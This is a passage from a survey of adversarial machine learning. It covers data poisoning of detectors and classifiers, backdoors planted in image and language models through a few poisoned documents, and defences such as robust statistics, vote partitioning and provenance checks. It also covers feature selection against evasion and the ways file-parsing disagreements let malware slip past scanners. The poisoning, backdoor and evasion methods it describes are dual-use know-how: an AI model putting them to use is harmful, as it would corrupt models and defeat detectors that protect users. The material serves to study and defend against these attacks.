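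An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic can send irregular bursts of extra traffic along the same route during the training week. The bursts increase the variance along that route, so PCA includes it among the normal directions, and the later flood can go undetected. Huang and colleagues report that extra traffic amounting to 10% of the average volume raised the flood's chance of escaping detection from 3.67% to 28%. They also note that the attacker cannot insert samples, because each sample measures everybody's traffic over a period of time. Attack strength is therefore naturally measured by the size of the change to the data, whereas for the spam filter it was measured by the number of added emails.

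The attacker can also start with very little extra traffic and add more each week, a method the researchers named "boiling frog". Before each weekly retraining, the detector discards the traffic that the previous week's model flagged, but that model is already slightly poisoned and flags less than it should. When the extra traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. Any sanitizer that filters new data using a model built from old data has this weakness.

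ANTIDOTE replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. The volumes 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker raises the last value to 100, the variance rises to about 1,254, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest, and sets its alarm threshold on the assumption that large deviations are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

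With poisoning, ANTIDOTE was much more accurate than the original detector. Without poisoning, it made about as many errors, so it gives up less accuracy on clean data than most defenses do. A median still breaks down when the attacker controls half the values. The poisoning schemes in the tests also worked by inflating variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use, so an attacker who studied its medians might do better.

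### Computing the most harmful sample

The attacks on SpamBayes and on the traffic detector came from people thinking about how each of these fairly simple models learns. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had a computer search for the harmful sample instead. They treated the features of one mislabelled training sample, x_c, as quantities to adjust, and looked for values that maximize the classifier's loss on a separate set of samples:

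maximize over x_c: Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ g(xₖ; x_c))

Here yₖ is the true class of sample xₖ, written as +1 or −1, and g(·; x_c) is the score from an SVM whose training data include x_c. The sum grows as the SVM gives more samples low or wrong scores.

The three researchers used calculus to avoid retraining the SVM for every possible move of x_c. A trained SVM satisfies equations that determine how its weights change when one training sample shifts slightly. The computer uses them to calculate the gradient, which is the direction of shift that increases the loss fastest. It moves the sample slightly in that direction, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops growing. The search may find a harmful sample that is not the most harmful one possible.

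In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, an attacker who added one image to the 100 used for training raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker knew the training data, so these figures describe a worst case.

The gradient method also helped designers, who need attack samples to evaluate a classifier's security. They previously had to invent poisoning samples for each classifier. With a gradient, they can generate them for any classifier whose response to its training data is smooth enough to calculate.

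### Attacks that pass the filter

The search that produced those attack samples did not account for sanitization, and a filter that discards unusual samples might well have removed them. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage an attacker could do if the designer used such a filter. They considered designers who first remove outliers, for example every sample too far from the centre of its class, and then fit the classifier with the lowest total loss.

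Let D_c be the n clean samples and F the set of all samples that the filter would let through. The attacker adds a limited number of samples, D_p, all from F. The loss of the resulting classifier on the clean data is at most

max over D_p in F of [ min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and L for the total loss. This holds because losses are never negative, so counting the poison samples as well can only raise the total. To calculate the bound, a program repeatedly adds the permitted sample that the current classifier handles worst, and then adjusts the classifier. At the end the designer has an upper bound and also a set of poison samples to try out. If the samples do nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the designer knows the true worst case quite precisely.

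The answer depended heavily on the data. Two image tasks, telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 and dogs from fish, were safe even with a simple filter. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, poison equal to 3% of the clean data could raise the error from 12% to 23%. The bound is approximate, since it assumes that data is plentiful and that the clean samples the filter removes matter little. It is also lowest when the filter knows the true centre of each class, because an attacker can move centres that are computed from the poisoned data.

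In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked several common types of filter, including ones that remove samples with no close neighbours and ones that remove samples the classifier fits badly. These filters had stopped earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang searched only among samples that the filter would accept, and placed the poison samples close together so that each one had neighbours and looked ordinary. With 3% poison, the error rose from 3% to 24% on a collection of spam and legitimate mail, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews.

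These results are the main reason to distrust a sanitizer that has been tested only against attacks designed without it in mind. Reject On Negative Impact looks vulnerable in the same way, because it evaluates messages one at a time, and a group of messages could do serious harm together even if each does little alone. A sanitizer still helps against crude attacks such as the dictionary emails, but the designer should test it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, before relying on it against stronger attacks.

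Paracha's doctoral thesis (2026) combines improved sanitization with adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from deliberately altered samples. Across decision trees, random forests, naive Bayes and neural networks, the combination kept accuracy above 90% and recall (the share of each class correctly identified) above 75% against three poisoning attacks. The method's success with such different classifiers is encouraging, but an attacker could try many attacks besides these three.

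### A guarantee from counting votes

Some defences hold against every attack of a given size, adaptive or not. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a guarantee by training many classifiers on separate parts of the data, much as Cretu and colleagues did with slices of time:

1. Assign each training sample to one of k groups by a hash, a number computed from the content of the sample itself.
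2. Train a separate classifier on each group.
3. Give each new input the class that most of the classifiers choose.

The hash assigns each sample to a group based only on that sample, so inserting a poison sample does not move any others. Only one classifier changes, and the attacker gains at most one vote. Suppose that 180 of 250 classifiers label an image a 7 and 70 label it a 1. Each poison sample can turn at most one vote from 7 to 1, which cuts the lead by two. The lead is 110, so 54 poison samples cannot change the result, whatever they contain.

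On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the decision for at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted samples, about 0.8% of the training set. On small colour photographs, they could do so against only nine, about 0.02%. The photographs are harder to classify, and each classifier is trained on only a fraction of the data, so the classifiers disagree more and the winning class leads by fewer votes. Training each classifier on less data also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, and accuracy falls further as the number of groups increases.

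Whether the guarantee is worth this trade-off depends on how many samples an attacker can supply. A limit of nine samples might reassure a hospital that collects its own scans, but anyone can send ten emails, so the same limit means very little for a spam filter.

### Training data from the open web

The early experiments involved one user's inbox or one organization's traffic. By the 2020s, developers were training image and language models on hundreds of millions of items from the web, and it was unclear whether an attacker could alter a useful share of them. Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could do so cheaply.

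Carlini and colleagues described two weaknesses. Large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images afresh. The content at an address can change after the curators have looked at it, and some of the domains expire and go on sale. The researchers estimated that by buying such domains they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60. The other weakness affects datasets built from periodic snapshots of pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the snapshot is taken first, the vandalism stays in the dataset. The researchers reported that ten popular datasets were open to attack, and they informed the maintainers.

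Under Kearns and Li's formula, poisoning 0.01% of the training data forces an average error of only about 0.01% over all inputs, but an attacker may care about very few of those inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples train the model to misclassify inputs that contain a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model performs normally on everything else, including the designer's test set. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted a backdoor in an image classifier by poisoning 300 of its three million training images, or 0.01%. They needed to poison only about three to make the classifier mislabel one chosen image.

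### When a share is the wrong measure

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the share of poisoned data might not be the right quantity to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if a trained model produced gibberish after the phrase.

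About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

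The SpamBayes formula shows how such a result can arise. When the filter has about as much spam as legitimate mail, a word that appears only in attack emails and legitimate mail scores close to s/(s + h), where s is the number of attack emails containing it and h is the number of legitimate messages containing it. If the word occurs in 2% of legitimate mail, h grows with the collection, so the attacker has to send proportionally more emails to achieve the same score. If it never occurs in legitimate mail, h stays at zero and a few attack emails are enough, however large the collection. Clean data protect a model only if they contain the same word or phrase as the poisoned data, and ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase. Language models are far more complicated than a word score, so this is only a plausible explanation of the 2025 result.

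The finding matters for security evaluation because designers often state the strength of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, as Biggio and colleagues did for the intrusion detector in 2014. Suppose a designer tests a model on 25,000 documents and finds that a backdoor needs 250 poisoned ones, or 1%. The designer then trains the real model on 25 million documents and concludes that an attacker would need 250,000, which seems out of reach. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, 250 would still be enough. A safer evaluation would plot performance against both the number and the share of poisoned samples, and repeat the test at several dataset sizes to see which predicts the damage.

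The study leaves open whether the same holds for classifiers such as spam filters and fraud detectors. Its models generate text, and its main attack made them produce nonsense after a rare phrase. It did not measure how many samples an attacker needs to raise a classifier's overall error. For that kind of harm, the share of poisoned samples almost certainly still matters, because the clean samples contradict them. The results of Carlini and Terzis suggest that a small number of poisoned samples can plant a backdoor in a classifier, but not that this number stays constant as the data grow. Even for language models, the finding may not extend to the leading systems, which have well over 13 billion parameters, or to behaviour more complicated than gibberish, which might need more poison.

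### Checking where data came from

If a few hundred samples can do harm, a filter that misses one in a thousand offers little reassurance, and controlling what enters the dataset becomes more attractive. Carlini and colleagues recommended measures that add little overhead for both of the weaknesses they found. For lists of web addresses, curators can publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that changes if even one bit of the item does. Anyone who downloads the item recomputes the code and discards the item if the two codes differ. For snapshots, curators can visit pages in random order, so that an attacker does not know when to edit a page, or include an edit only after moderators have had time to undo it.

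A strict hash check can throw away good data, because a website changes every hash when it resizes its pictures or saves them in a new format. If developers relax the check to keep those pictures, an attacker regains some ability to alter the data.

Official guidance now includes similar measures. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in allied countries, advises organizations to record the provenance of their data: where each item came from and who has handled it. It also recommends hashes to detect changes and digital signatures to confirm who made them. If a supplier later turns out to be malicious, the designer can use the provenance records to remove all of that supplier's data and retrain, without having to identify the poisoned items.

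Both kinds of check protect data between collection and training. They do not show whether an item was already harmful when the curators first saw it, so they work best when the original source is trustworthy, as with a hospital's own scans. The dictionary emails of 2008 would pass all of these checks, because each was an unaltered message with a correct label.

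## From 2006: choosing features that are hard to manipulate

After collecting the data, the designer chooses which features the classifier will use. The classical advice is to keep only the few that are most informative about the class, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues did when selecting words as features. They ranked the words without considering how easily a spammer could change them.

In the two-filter example, each of the five words separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly. A designer looking for the smallest set with full accuracy could keep only "pills", producing filter A, which a spammer defeats by hiding that word. The other four words don't improve accuracy when spammers hide nothing, but filter B, which uses all five, still catches spam with three of them hidden.

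### Training for the loss of the best features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier to expect the loss of its most useful features. They assumed that up to K features of any sample may drop to zero in operation, as when a spammer misspells a word or a pixel in a camera dies. For a sample x of class y (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate), feature j contributes y·wⱼxⱼ towards the correct decision. The most harmful deletion removes the K largest contributions. If these add up to s, the loss on the sample is

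max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + s)

An ordinary SVM uses the same loss without s, which gives filters A and B both zero loss on a spam message that contains all five words. With s included and K = 1, filter A scores the message at 2 but can lose a contribution of 4, so its loss is 3. Filter B scores it at 3 and can lose only 1, so its loss stays at zero. Training on the loss with s therefore favours filter B.

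Globerson and Roweis trained their classifier on just 50 emails from a public collection with 57 word features. It made fewer errors than an SVM whether or not they deleted words from the test messages. On mail from one author's inbox, it did better than the SVM for up to 20 deletions. With more deletions, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

These tests were milder than the attack the method prepares for. The deletions were random, and Globerson and Roweis chose K using messages with the same number of deletions as the test messages, a number a designer would not know in advance. With so few training messages, some of the advantage probably came from less overfitting. The method also covers only hidden words, so it does not account for a spammer who adds a word the message lacked, such as "linguistics".

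### Spreading the weight

A simpler approach is to spread the weight over many features, so that no small group of words determines the decision. Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed this for linear classifiers in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* similarly penalizes the largest weight, which leads to classifiers that use many features.

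This work produced a measure called weight evenness. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, define it as follows. Sort the d weights by absolute value, largest first, and let Fₖ be the share of the total that the first k weights hold. Then

E = 2/(d − 1) × [ d − (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_d) ]

In filter A, "pills" has all the weight, so all five shares are 1, their sum is 5, and E = (2/4) × (5 − 5) = 0. In filter B, the shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, their sum is 3, and E = (2/4) × (5 − 3) = 1. These are the lowest and highest possible values of E.

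Designers can calculate evenness from the weights without simulating an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could replace a direct measure, the hardness of evasion, which is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious sample accepted, averaged over the malicious samples. In the toy example, the hardness of evasion is 1 for filter A and 4 for filter B, so the two measures agree. But when the researchers trained 200 linear classifiers, each on 200 samples, the correlation between the measures was almost zero.

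One likely reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that evenness doesn't take the data into account. If spam contained only three of filter B's five words, a spammer would need to hide two words instead of four, but E would still be 1. Another possible reason is that the 200 classifiers, all trained in the same way, differed so little in evenness that any relationship was hard to see. Spreading the weight may still be useful, but the result shows that a designer can't rank candidate classifiers by evenness and skip the simulated attack.

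### Words that can stand in for each other

Spammers can often replace a word instead of hiding it. Lowd and Meek's measure of cost counts replacing "money" with "cash" as two changes, one deletion and one addition. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argued that this count is too high, because the message is just as effective afterwards. They grouped interchangeable features into classes and did not count swaps within a class. In tests on Enron email, where the swaps were small misspellings, evasion became much easier.

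Feature selection makes these swaps more effective. If the designer keeps "money" and drops "cash" because the two words give nearly the same information, a spammer who writes "cash" instead removes the evidence. If the filter uses both words, "cash" still counts against the message.

Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network on the Enron mail, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, and let a simulated spammer respond to each filter. The number of words that gave the lowest error was usually larger under attack than on clean mail. A designer who picks the number by cross-validation will therefore tend to pick too few.

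They proposed two remedies. One replaces each class with a single feature that records whether *any* of its members occurs, so swapping "money" for "cash" does not change the feature's value. This often worked well on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on the messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues collected. It also requires the designer to know the substitutes in advance.

The other remedy is to choose the weights by playing against simulated spammers. The program finds the best weights against a list of known attacks, lets the spammers respond, adds their new attacks to the list, and repeats until no new ones appear. This method had the lowest error on all three collections in the study, ahead of two game-based classifiers from earlier work. When the spammers could make more queries, the program gave non-zero weights to more words, so it adjusted the amount of feature selection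 to the attacker's strength. In the main comparison, however, the spammers could make only five or ten queries, while Lowd and Meek's attacks used thousands.

### Making security part of the selection criterion

Zhang and colleagues built the simulated attack into feature selection itself. Their method looks for the set θ of m features that solves

maximize G(θ) + λ S(θ)

where G is the clean performance of a classifier trained on those features, S is its hardness of evasion, and λ determines how much security counts. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method adds one feature at a time:

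1. Start with no features.
2. For each unused feature, add it provisionally, train the classifier, and estimate G and S by cross-validation. To estimate S, run the best available evasion attack on the malicious samples and count the changes.
3. Divide λ by the largest S found in this round, so that the balance between G and S does not shift as the set grows.
4. Keep the feature with the highest G + λS.
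5. Return to step 2 until the set contains m features.

A second version starts with all the features and removes one at a time. Both versions are slow. Choosing 100 words out of 500 means comparing 45,050 candidate sets and simulating attacks on each. But the designer selects features before deployment, when time usually matters less.

Zhang and colleagues chose the largest λ that, without an attack, lowered the classifier's detection rate by no more than 1%. They measured this rate as the share of malicious samples caught when the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate ones. Of the three values they tried, the rule selected 0.5 for spam and 0.9 for malware in PDF files. It usefully makes explicit how much accuracy the designer will give up, though the 1% limit is a judgement, and a bank and an email provider might choose different limits.

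The spam test used the TREC 2007 collection and a linear SVM, and compared the method with ordinary feature selection at 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. With no attack, there was no statistically significant difference. When a spammer changed up to 20 words per message, the method always caught significantly more spam, whether the spammer knew the filter exactly or practised on a surrogate classifier trained on 500 other emails. However, 20 changes still got nearly all spam through, even for the spammer with the surrogate.

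The comparison probably understates what security-aware selection could do. To keep the computation manageable, Zhang and colleagues first cut more than 20,000 words to 500, ranking them only by how informative they were about the class. This may have removed words that were slightly less informative but harder for an attacker to avoid.

The evidence from PDF malware is weaker. The features were counts of 114 keywords that mark the objects in a file, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The security-aware method did better on average, but results varied widely between runs, perhaps because the training sets contained only 500 files. Few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. The method was significantly better against an attacker with a surrogate classifier when it used 23, 46 or 68 features and the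 attacker added more than three keywords.

Most of the selected keywords occur more often in malicious files than in benign ones, and an attacker who can only add keywords cannot reduce their counts to normal levels. A designer could favour such features directly, which would take less computation than simulating attacks, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Poisoning the choice of features

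The methods above assume that the training data are clean. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested what happens to feature selection when they are not. They attacked three methods that select features while fitting a linear classifier. All three minimize

(1/n) Σ ½(g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Ω(w)

Here λ controls the strength of a penalty Ω on the weights. LASSO uses Σ|wⱼ|, which pushes the weights of less useful features to exactly zero. Ridge regression uses ½Σwⱼ², which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero, so the designer keeps the features with the largest weights. The elastic net combines the two penalties, here in equal parts.

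The attack adapts the 2012 gradient search for harmful SVM training samples. It adjusts each poison sample in turn and revisits earlier ones as the others change.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 300 PDF files, each described by 114 keyword counts, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five runs. With LASSO, the error rate rose from 2% to about 20% when 75 poisoned files made up 20% of the training set. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and giving them the wrong label did much less damage. An attacker with a surrogate training set did about as well as one with the real set, so keeping the training data secret offers little protection.

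To see whether the attack changed the selected features, Xiao and colleagues used a stability index that Ludmila Kuncheva had proposed in 2007. For two sets of k features out of d, with r features in common, it is

I = (r·d − k²) / (k(d − k))

Suppose a method selects 30 of the 114 keywords before an attack and 30 after it, and 15 appear in both sets. Then the index is I = (15 × 114 − 900) / (30 × 84) = 810/2,520, or about 0.32. This is below one half, even though half the features are the same, because two random sets of 30 would share about eight keywords by chance. The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for random ones.

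For LASSO, the index fell almost to zero with less than 5% poisoned data, or about 15 files. The features it selected then resembled those selected from clean data no more than a random set would. Ridge was more robust, probably because it spreads the weight over more features, so each training file has less influence on the ranking.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but their experiment shows only that an attacker can disrupt the selection, not make the designer choose a particular set. A low index also does not always mean much harm. If two keywords nearly always appear together, replacing one with the other lowers the index but hardly affects the errors. The tenfold rise in error is clearer evidence of damage, though it took more poison.

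### An argument for fewer features

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion about evasion, arguing that selecting features with LASSO makes linear classifiers more secure. They said earlier researchers had compared classifiers unfairly, because three changes are a bigger distortion when a classifier uses 10 features than when it uses 1,000. They therefore divided the smallest change that evades the classifier by a factor that grows with the number of features. This factor equals the number of features when the attacker's effort is measured as the total amount of change.

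The conclusion depends heavily on that division. Suppose that a 10-word filter fails after 3 changes and a 1,000-word filter after 30. Dividing by the number of words gives scores of 0.3 and 0.03, so the small filter looks ten times as secure. But a spammer cares about how many words of the pitch survive, not what share of the filter's vocabulary changed, and getting past the large filter takes ten times as many changes. In Bao and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, fooling the classifier took three times as much total change, before division, with all 784 pixels as with the best 10.

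Fewer features did make the classifier harder to fool when they measured an attack by the largest change to any single pixel, and this result doesn't depend on the division. A property of linear classifiers explains the difference. If the attacker's changes can total at most c, the score can shift by at most c times the largest weight, so the designer should keep the largest weight small. If the attacker can change every feature by up to c, the score can shift by up to c times the sum of the absolute weights, which LASSO penalizes. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) had already reported that the right penalty depends on the kind of evasion attack.

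Using fewer features can therefore help against an attacker who adds faint noise to a whole image. Spammers and malware authors usually make a few large changes instead, so the earlier warning still applies when defending against them.

Bao and colleagues also found that successful attacks differed more from normal data when the classifier used fewer features, and argued that this would make them easier to detect. But the distance between two sets of clean samples grew at about the same rate, so the attacks stood out no more from ordinary variation. The attacks were also not designed to avoid a detector. Using fewer features reduced accuracy too, by about 4.5% for the 10-pixel digit classifier. Xiao and colleagues found LASSO the easiest method to disrupt when an attacker can influence the training data.

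### Features the malware needs

Some features are much harder to alter than others because the attack stops working without them, but counting changes treats them all as equally easy to alter. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature conserved if changing it on its own would break the malicious function. For example, a PDF file that attacks the reader's computer through a script needs an object that holds the script.

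They studied two kinds of detectors. SL2013 and its successor Hidost check which paths occur in the tree of objects that makes up a PDF file. PDFRate uses properties such as file size and keyword counts. The main attack, EvadeML, modifies real files by inserting, deleting and swapping objects at random. It runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still does harm, then creates further versions from the most promising ones.

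Tong and colleagues retrained each detector on attacks simulated in three ways. The first altered feature vectors directly, the second did the same but left the conserved features unchanged, and the third used EvadeML to produce working files. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on altered vectors | Retrained with conserved features fixed | Retrained on working files |
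|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (6,087 features) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (961 features) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features (135) | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features (135) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Retraining SL2013 and Hidost on freely altered vectors prepared them for many attacks that no working file could carry out, but left them open to real ones. Keeping eight features fixed for SL2013 and seven for Hidost largely closed the gap. The most surprising result is in the last row, where recording only whether each PDFRate property was zero stopped EvadeML without retraining.

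Ordinary feature selection does not specifically look for conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a LASSO-type penalty to pick eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. Some features are good predictors only because attackers haven't bothered to change them. For instance, malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, but an attacker can easily add one.

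A designer cannot rely on conserved features alone, either. A classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware while raising false alarms on 4% of harmless files. Many harmless files also contain scripts. Conserved features are more useful for limiting the simulated attacker than as a complete feature set.

Tong and colleagues then tried attacks that the detectors had not trained on. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files did badly against several of them. MalGAN, an attack that adds features typical of harmless files, got past most of these detectors every time but never got past those retrained with conserved features fixed. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate was also vulnerable to some of the new attacks, so its perfect score against EvadeML was misleading. Training on one realistic attack can evidently teach a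 classifier to recognize patterns specific to that attack.

Conserved features also depend on the code that extracts them. One attack wrote the name "JavaScript" in hexadecimal, which PDF readers decode but PDFRate's extractor did not. The malware still contained its script, but the extractor missed the feature. A classifier that used only conserved features caught none of these files. The yes-or-no PDFRate detector retrained with those features held fixed still caught 98%, because it also used other features.

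The study covers one file format, and its main test used 100 files. But it gives designers a good reason to identify what an attack needs to work before they look for the features that best predict it.

### From feature vectors to working programs

Turning an altered vector back into a working file is harder for software in general. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes feature extraction as a function φ that turns an object z, such as an app, into a vector x = φ(z). An attacker can calculate which vector x′ would evade the classifier, but usually cannot run φ backwards to get an app with that vector. There may be no such app, or there may be many, most of which don't work.

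They list four things that anyone who simulates an attack on real objects should specify:

- **Available changes.** The attacker may be able to add code to an app but not remove any.
- **Preserved function.** The altered app must still do what the attacker wants, which the attacker can check with automated tests.
- **Plausibility.** A human analyst who examines the app should find nothing odd.
- **Resistance to preprocessing.** The changes must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

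For example, an earlier attack on Android malware detectors added permissions to the list an app requests. The app still works, but a program that deletes unused permissions would undo the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that transplants working pieces of other apps into malware. A piece that contains one desired feature usually brings others, which they call side-effect features, and some of these make the app look more suspicious. The attacker therefore has to judge each transplant by its total effect on the score.

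They tested the attack on a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded both DREBIN, a well-known linear detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the size of each weight so that a few features can't dominate. Altering an app took a few minutes on average. Spreading the weight across more features therefore did not stop an attacker who could add many features at once.

This result also limits what a designer can learn from hardness of evasion. Counting changes makes sense for spam, because every altered word may weaken the pitch. But an app can contain a lot of extra code without losing any of its function, so a detector that fails only after 100 changes may be hardly safer than one that fails after 10. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and suggested simulating only changes that known tools can make to real files, even if the resulting attacks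 are weaker than the best ones in theory.

Research on attacks that use real apps has continued. By 2023, other researchers had published attacks on Android detectors that need only the detector's answers to queries. *DroidBreaker* (June 2026) presents further attacks that produce working apps and target these detectors. A designer who tests a malware detector only on altered vectors is therefore giving it an easier test than attackers will, or simply a different one.

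### When the network finds its own features

Designers of a neural network for images usually supply pixels instead of choosing features, and training determines which patterns the inner layers respond to. The network can still learn features that predict well but are easy for an attacker to change.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. They attributed these errors to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the class but that tiny changes can reverse. Robust features, such as the shape of an ear, survive such changes.

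In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took images of one class, say dogs, and altered them slightly until a network classified them as another, say cats. They then labelled these images "cat", although people still saw dogs, and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on unaltered photographs, so it must have learned something true about cats from the altered images. When they instead built training images that kept only robust features, ordinary training produced a network that was much harder to fool.

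Training selects features that predict the class, regardless of how easily an attacker can change them, so the resulting model has the same weakness as one whose designer keeps "pills" or relies on missing author names. To get robust features, designers have to change the training objective, for instance by training on attacked images, so part of feature selection happens during model selection.

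Other researchers dispute how much this explanation covers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, since they may help only networks trained in the way that produced them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of trained weights. Better features would not remove those blind spots, and a designer can find them only by attacking the trained network.

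## From 2014: securing the preprocessing step

Preprocessing is everything a system does to a raw input before it computes features, such as parsing a file, resizing an image or splitting text into tokens. The spam filter of Androutsopoulos and colleagues, for example, discarded attachments and HTML tags and reduced each word to its base form. Programmers usually write this code by hand, and training does not change it.

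Attackers can exploit the preprocessing step without knowing any of the classifier's weights. In 2006, spammers put text into images, which never reach the classifier if the filter discards attachments. The spelling "v.ia.g.ra" works against any filter that splits words at full stops, because the classifier receives four fragments instead of a word in its vocabulary.

In 2013, Roli and colleagues placed preprocessing in the first step of design, next to data acquisition, and wrote that attackers can target every step. But their attacker model did not cover preprocessing. In their second 2014 paper, they warned that parsing errors can let attackers evade a complex system. Security evaluations miss these errors when they simulate attacks by altering feature vectors, as the 2014 spam experiment did, because such attacks skip the preprocessing code. A classifier can have an excellent security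 evaluation curve and still be useless if attackers can keep the harmful part of a file from reaching it.

### Two programs, one file

The best early evidence came from antivirus software. Jana and Shmatikov tested 36 scanners in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012). A scanner must identify a file's type and then find the parts that could contain a virus. The program that later opens the file interprets it separately, and if the two disagree, the scanner may examine the wrong data. Jana and Shmatikov called attacks on file-type identification chameleon attacks and attacks on the second step, parsing, werewolf attacks.

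They used five simple viruses that the scanners already recognized, and changed only the data that describe the file's type and structure. An attack succeeded if a scanner caught the original file but missed the altered one, and the intended program still processed the altered file correctly. They found 45 such attacks, some by hand and some with a program that altered header fields automatically. Every scanner was vulnerable to attacks of both kinds.

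| Change to the infected file | Why the virus still works | Scanners that missed it (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the header byte that gives the byte order of a Linux program | Linux does not check this byte | 12 |
| Add six random bytes to the end of a compressed archive | The unpacking program ignores them | 8 |
| Put a harmless TAR archive in front of an infected ZIP archive | A ZIP program skips the first part | 20 |

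Three of the attacks also got past Gmail's scanner, although the researchers did not know which product it was.

The obvious remedy is a better parser, but Jana and Shmatikov explain why that is so hard to write. Suppose that any of the programs P₁, …, Pₙ might open a file x. The scanner then has to examine

P₁(x) ∪ P₂(x) ∪ … ∪ Pₙ(x)

which is everything that any of them would extract. A mail server that protects thousands of people does not know which programs they use, and it would have to reproduce each program's bugs as well as its intended behaviour. It cannot simply reject malformed files either, because up to 68% of the Windows programs in circulation departed from the official format. Even closely related programs disagree. When a TAR archive gave the wrong length for its contents, the standard Linux tool extracted them with a warning, but a graphical program built on that same tool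 reported a failure.

A more promising approach is to parse the file only once. The application that opens the file can pass the parsed contents to the detector and wait for its verdict. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* similarly suggests building a detector into the PDF reader. However, malware that exploits a bug in the parser can then run before the detector checks the file. Jana and Shmatikov would limit the harm by giving the parser very few privileges. Their solution suits a user's own computer, but not a mail server, which has no access to its users' applications.

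The tests were not specific to learned classifiers, and antivirus companies can fix each of the 45 flaws. But a learned classifier also depends on a parser. The PDF attack that wrote "JavaScript" in hexadecimal, described in the previous section, exploited the same kind of disagreement.

### Capping what one file can contribute

Even a parser that reads a file correctly may pass on values an attacker has chosen. In the PDF studies, the features were keyword counts, and attackers can add as many keywords as they like. Xiao and colleagues therefore capped each count at 20, then divided by 20 so that every feature lay between 0 and 1. They noted that without a cap, an attacker could influence training arbitrarily.

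For example, suppose 300 training files each contain a certain keyword twice, and an attacker adds one file that contains it 30,000 times. The average count rises from 2 to about 102 without the cap, but only to 2.06 with it. The linear classifiers that Xiao and colleagues studied minimize squared errors, so a single extreme file can distort their weights in much the same way.

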